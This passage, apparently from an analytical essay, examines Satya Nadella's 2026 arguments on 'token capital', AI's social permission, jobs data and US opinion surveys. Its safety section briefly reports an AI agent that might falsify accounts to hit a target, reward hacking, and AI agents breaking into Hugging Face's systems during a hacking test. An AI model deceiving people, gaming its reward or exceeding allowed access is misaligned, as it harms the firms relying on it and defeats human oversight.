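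To avoid this, he wants each company to build "token capital" alongside its human capital (what employees know and can do). Token capital is AI capability that the company itself controls.

An insurer, for example, might have an AI model draft decisions on claims. Experienced staff correct the drafts, and the insurer uses some of the corrections to write a test for good decisions and others to train a model it controls. If the new version scores higher on the test, the insurer adopts it, and the staff move on to correcting harder cases. Nadella calls this process "hill-climbing", a computer science term for repeatedly taking whichever step raises the score. The insurer can later replace the underlying model and keep the test, the corrections and anything else it has built around them.

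In September, Nadella suggested on the All-In podcast that a company can check whether it really has this independence by swapping in a different model and seeing whether the results collapse. Lin (2026) published a Chinese version of the conversation, *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, in which Nadella compares a careless AI contract to buying a database from a seller who then claims to own everything the customer stores in it.

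The idea addresses how to divide the money between AI companies and their customers, but it does much less for employees. In the insurer's case, the valuable knowledge came from the claims staff, but the insurer owns the token capital. If it is unfair for a model company to absorb a customer's knowledge and sell it back, the staff could make much the same complaint about their employer. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, objected that the essay leaves out the likelihood that companies will need fewer people. Nadella would presumably reply that staff who keep improving the system remain valuable. That may be true of the best claims assessor, but an insurer doesn't need 300 people to correct a model that is nearly always right.

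### What changed after January

Nadella had already raised distribution at Davos in January. Manual do Usuário, a Brazilian technology site, quotes him as saying that AI's benefits must be "much more evenly spread" if it is not to be a bubble. But he treated distribution then as a sign of whether the investment would pay off, not as a condition of social permission.

By June, Nadella had made distribution a condition of permission, along with jobs and people's sense that they have some control over what happens to them. This is closer to the research on mining, which found that acceptance depends on fair shares and trust as well as on the size of the benefits. It also makes his prediction easier to defend, because so many possible causes can explain almost any backlash after it has happened. In January he would have had to attribute a backlash to useless products, but by June he could attribute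 it to layoffs, monopoly or frightening talk.

In September Nadella added a second condition, saying that AI must be under human control as well as help humanity. On 13 September he wrote on X that if AI is "not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing", according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He was discussing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Compton (2026) reported the same post in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. Later that month, *I think we are way too self-obsessed* (Endicott, 2026) took its title from his description of the AI industry and reported his view that ordinary people want to see the benefits. This is close to his complaint in January that people were admiring the technology instead of using it.

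### An argument that suits Microsoft

Microsoft had a commercial reason to dislike a future with three dominant models, because none of the three was its own. The Journal reported that Microsoft had trailed in building frontier models and was instead trying to turn models into a commodity. In the weeks around the interview, Microsoft released cheap models and an agent that lets customers choose among models from several suppliers, and it considered hosting a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If models become cheap and interchangeable, more of the profit goes to whoever runs the computers and owns the software people use at work.

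Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, called the essay's opening line excellent for Microsoft's chief executive, since "Microsoft is the ecosystem business". Still, Ojha thought he was probably right. unhypedai, in *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, also accepted the danger but noted that Microsoft would suffer if a few model companies took all the value. The Next Web went further and described Microsoft as one of the largest concentrations of AI power on Earth. It cited a reported plan to spend $190 billion on data centers and capacity in 2026, somewhat more than the company's later guidance, and noted that Microsoft remains OpenAI's biggest backer.

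A Microsoft spokesman told the Journal that the company would continue its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and that Nadella's push was not a "zero-sum game". This answers the suggestion that Nadella wants to ruin his partners, but not the concern that companies may stop depending on one model only to depend on Microsoft instead.

An extended version of Nadella's own test could settle that. A customer could try replacing Microsoft, not just the model, and see how much of its token capital it could still use. If the insurer's corrections, tests and trained model all work equally well on a rival's computers, Nadella is offering real independence. If they work only inside Microsoft's products, customers can choose their model but still depend on Microsoft.

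### Jobs at Microsoft and elsewhere

Microsoft's own record makes Nadella's advice about jobs harder to accept. In July 2025 Fortune put the company's layoffs that year at more than 15,000, while the business was thriving. Nadella called this the "enigma of success". In his memo to staff he said the decisions weighed heavily on him and that total headcount was relatively unchanged. But a steady headcount is little comfort to the people who were laid off, and it can hide many layoffs if the company hires replacements.

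Microsoft laid off 15,000 people despite record investment in AI and ample opportunity to reorganize jobs around it. The layoffs don't show that AI replaced those workers, since the company was also spending heavily on data centers and removing layers of management.

Frightening predictions came from Microsoft as well as its rivals. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had said that AI would automate white-collar work within 18 months. He later clarified that he meant AI would take over repetitive tasks, not replace people entirely, according to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says AI should benefit everyone*. People who saw only the first headline would have heard Microsoft make the kind of prediction Nadella was telling others to avoid.

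So far, the evidence shows weaker employment for some young workers but no general collapse in jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers ("No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", August 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount ("Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people", October 2026).

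Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (Head Topics, November 2026). The other two results may therefore partly reflect causes other than AI. Interest rates, or a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, could hurt young applicants in the same occupations that AI affects, and comparing occupations only partly removes these effects.

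The executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* also expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees in a companion survey expected a small increase. A fall that small would be hard to see in national statistics, but if it came mostly from entry-level hiring, many families would notice a graduate who couldn't find work.

### Use has risen, but approval hasn't followed

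American surveys do not show people becoming more favorable toward AI as more of them use it, although the trend in opinion depends on the period and the question asked. If usefulness alone earned consent, opinion should improve as use spreads.

| Survey of Americans | What it asked | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ever used ChatGPT | 18% (July 2023) | 34% (early 2025) |
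| Gallup | Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 21% (2023) | 40% (2025) |
| Quinnipiac University | Never used AI tools | 33% (April 2025) | 27% (March 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 50% (June 2025) |
| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
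| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

Nearly all of the increase in concern in Pew's surveys came between 2022, when 38 percent were more concerned than excited, and 2023, when 52 percent were. ChatGPT had come out only about two weeks before the 2022 survey. After 2023, concern stayed level for two years while the share of people who had used ChatGPT almost doubled. Gallup and Bentley found that opinion softened over the same two years, mostly because more people said AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

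Quinnipiac's results are the most recent and the clearest case of use rising while approval falls. An NBC News poll in March 2026 also found that more registered voters viewed AI negatively (46 percent) than positively (26 percent). Among people aged 14 to 29, who use AI a great deal, Gallup found that the share who felt excited about it fell from 36 to 22 percent in a year and the share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent, though their use of it had not dropped.

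AI use and disapproval of AI have both risen, and many of the people who disapprove are users themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, but only 27 percent had never used it. Even if every non-user expected harm, the other 28 points must have come from users, who made up 73 percent of adults. So at least 38 percent of users (28 ÷ 73) expected more harm than good.

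This counts against the idea that usefulness is enough, but less than it might seem, because people who have used AI haven't necessarily found it useful. Some tried it once, and some use it because their employer told them to. Nadella's January warning was also about results, not how many people use AI. He could reasonably say that approval has fallen because those results haven't arrived, in which case the surveys would support his claim.

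The reasons people give help distinguish the two versions. The jump from 56 to 70 percent expecting fewer jobs fits the June version, since workers who expect AI to take over office work presumably think it can do it. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 55 percent of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Electricity matters too. In a 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, about four in ten adults were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment. AP-NORC also found that year that 60 percent used AI to look for information at least sometimes, so the two groups probably overlap.

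Comparisons between countries also suggest that consent depends on more than usefulness. The public relations firm Edelman, which runs a yearly survey of trust, found in 2025 that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. In a later Edelman poll, 49 percent of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17 percent embraced it, while in China 10 percent rejected it and 54 percent embraced it. Chatbots in the two countries do much the same things, so their usefulness can't explain a gap that wide. Confidence in the economy, the government and the companies may explain more of it, though some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes.

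### Safety as a separate condition

The strongest critics of the January version think it leaves out danger. People may refuse a product because it is unsafe, even if they agree it is useful. Nobody doubted that Italy's nuclear reactors produced electricity, but Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had shut its reactors by 1990.

With AI agents, the two qualities can even increase together. On the All-In podcast, Nadella gave the example of asking an agent to improve a company's working capital, the money it has available for daily operations. The agent might falsify the accounts to reach its target. An agent that understands accounting better will be more useful for doing the task honestly, but also better at hiding falsified accounts.

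That podcast appeared on 15 September 2026, during an unusually public argument about such risks. Amodei had just published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could catch up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk. If the public believed even a small part of that, benefits such as shorter hospital queues might not seem worth the risk.

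Nadella accepted much of the argument. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and said that control of the technology must not rest with "a handful of entities". In the version Lin published, he also says that no amount of testing is too much and that testers must not become too close to the developers they check. Microsoft then released a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026). It therefore puts human control ahead of usefulness when the two conflict, although Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

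Nadella objected more to the tone of the debate than to its content. When a database loses customers' data, he said, engineers stop the release, fix the bug and carry on. He applied this comparison to an incident in which AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said some of the causes were ordinary mistakes, such as badly configured software and missing monitoring, and he wanted better engineering instead of panic.

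The comparison works for the ordinary mistakes but less well for reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. An engineer can usually trace a database bug to particular lines of code and check that the repair has worked. Nadella conceded that science does not yet fully understand reward hacking or what goes on inside these models. The advice to stop work until someone fixes the problem is sensible, but a fix could take a long time.

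His other reply is that alarm itself erodes support, which was part of the complaint in June. Bellamy (2026), in *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad*, took this as an objection to honesty. That is unfair to Nadella, who said in the interview that narrative alone would not help, but it identifies a real difficulty. Warnings could make people hostile to AI and still be true. If they are true, it is sensible for the public to withdraw its support after hearing them, and a company that kept quiet to protect its access to electricity would deserve to lose that access.

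In an essay, Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, also asks how anyone can be sure that superintelligence will do much more good than harm, and how certain people can be of keeping control. Having published this, Microsoft would find it hard to blame its competitors for worrying the public.

Evidence on how the warnings affect opinion is limited. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, so Nadella is probably right that alarming talk has some effect. But whichever headlines they read, participants remained more worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested short news items, and a researcher who publicly resigns from an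 AI company may be more persuasive. Hostility to data centers is also older than the September argument. Microsoft had left Caledonia almost a year earlier, after residents complained about farmland and noise.
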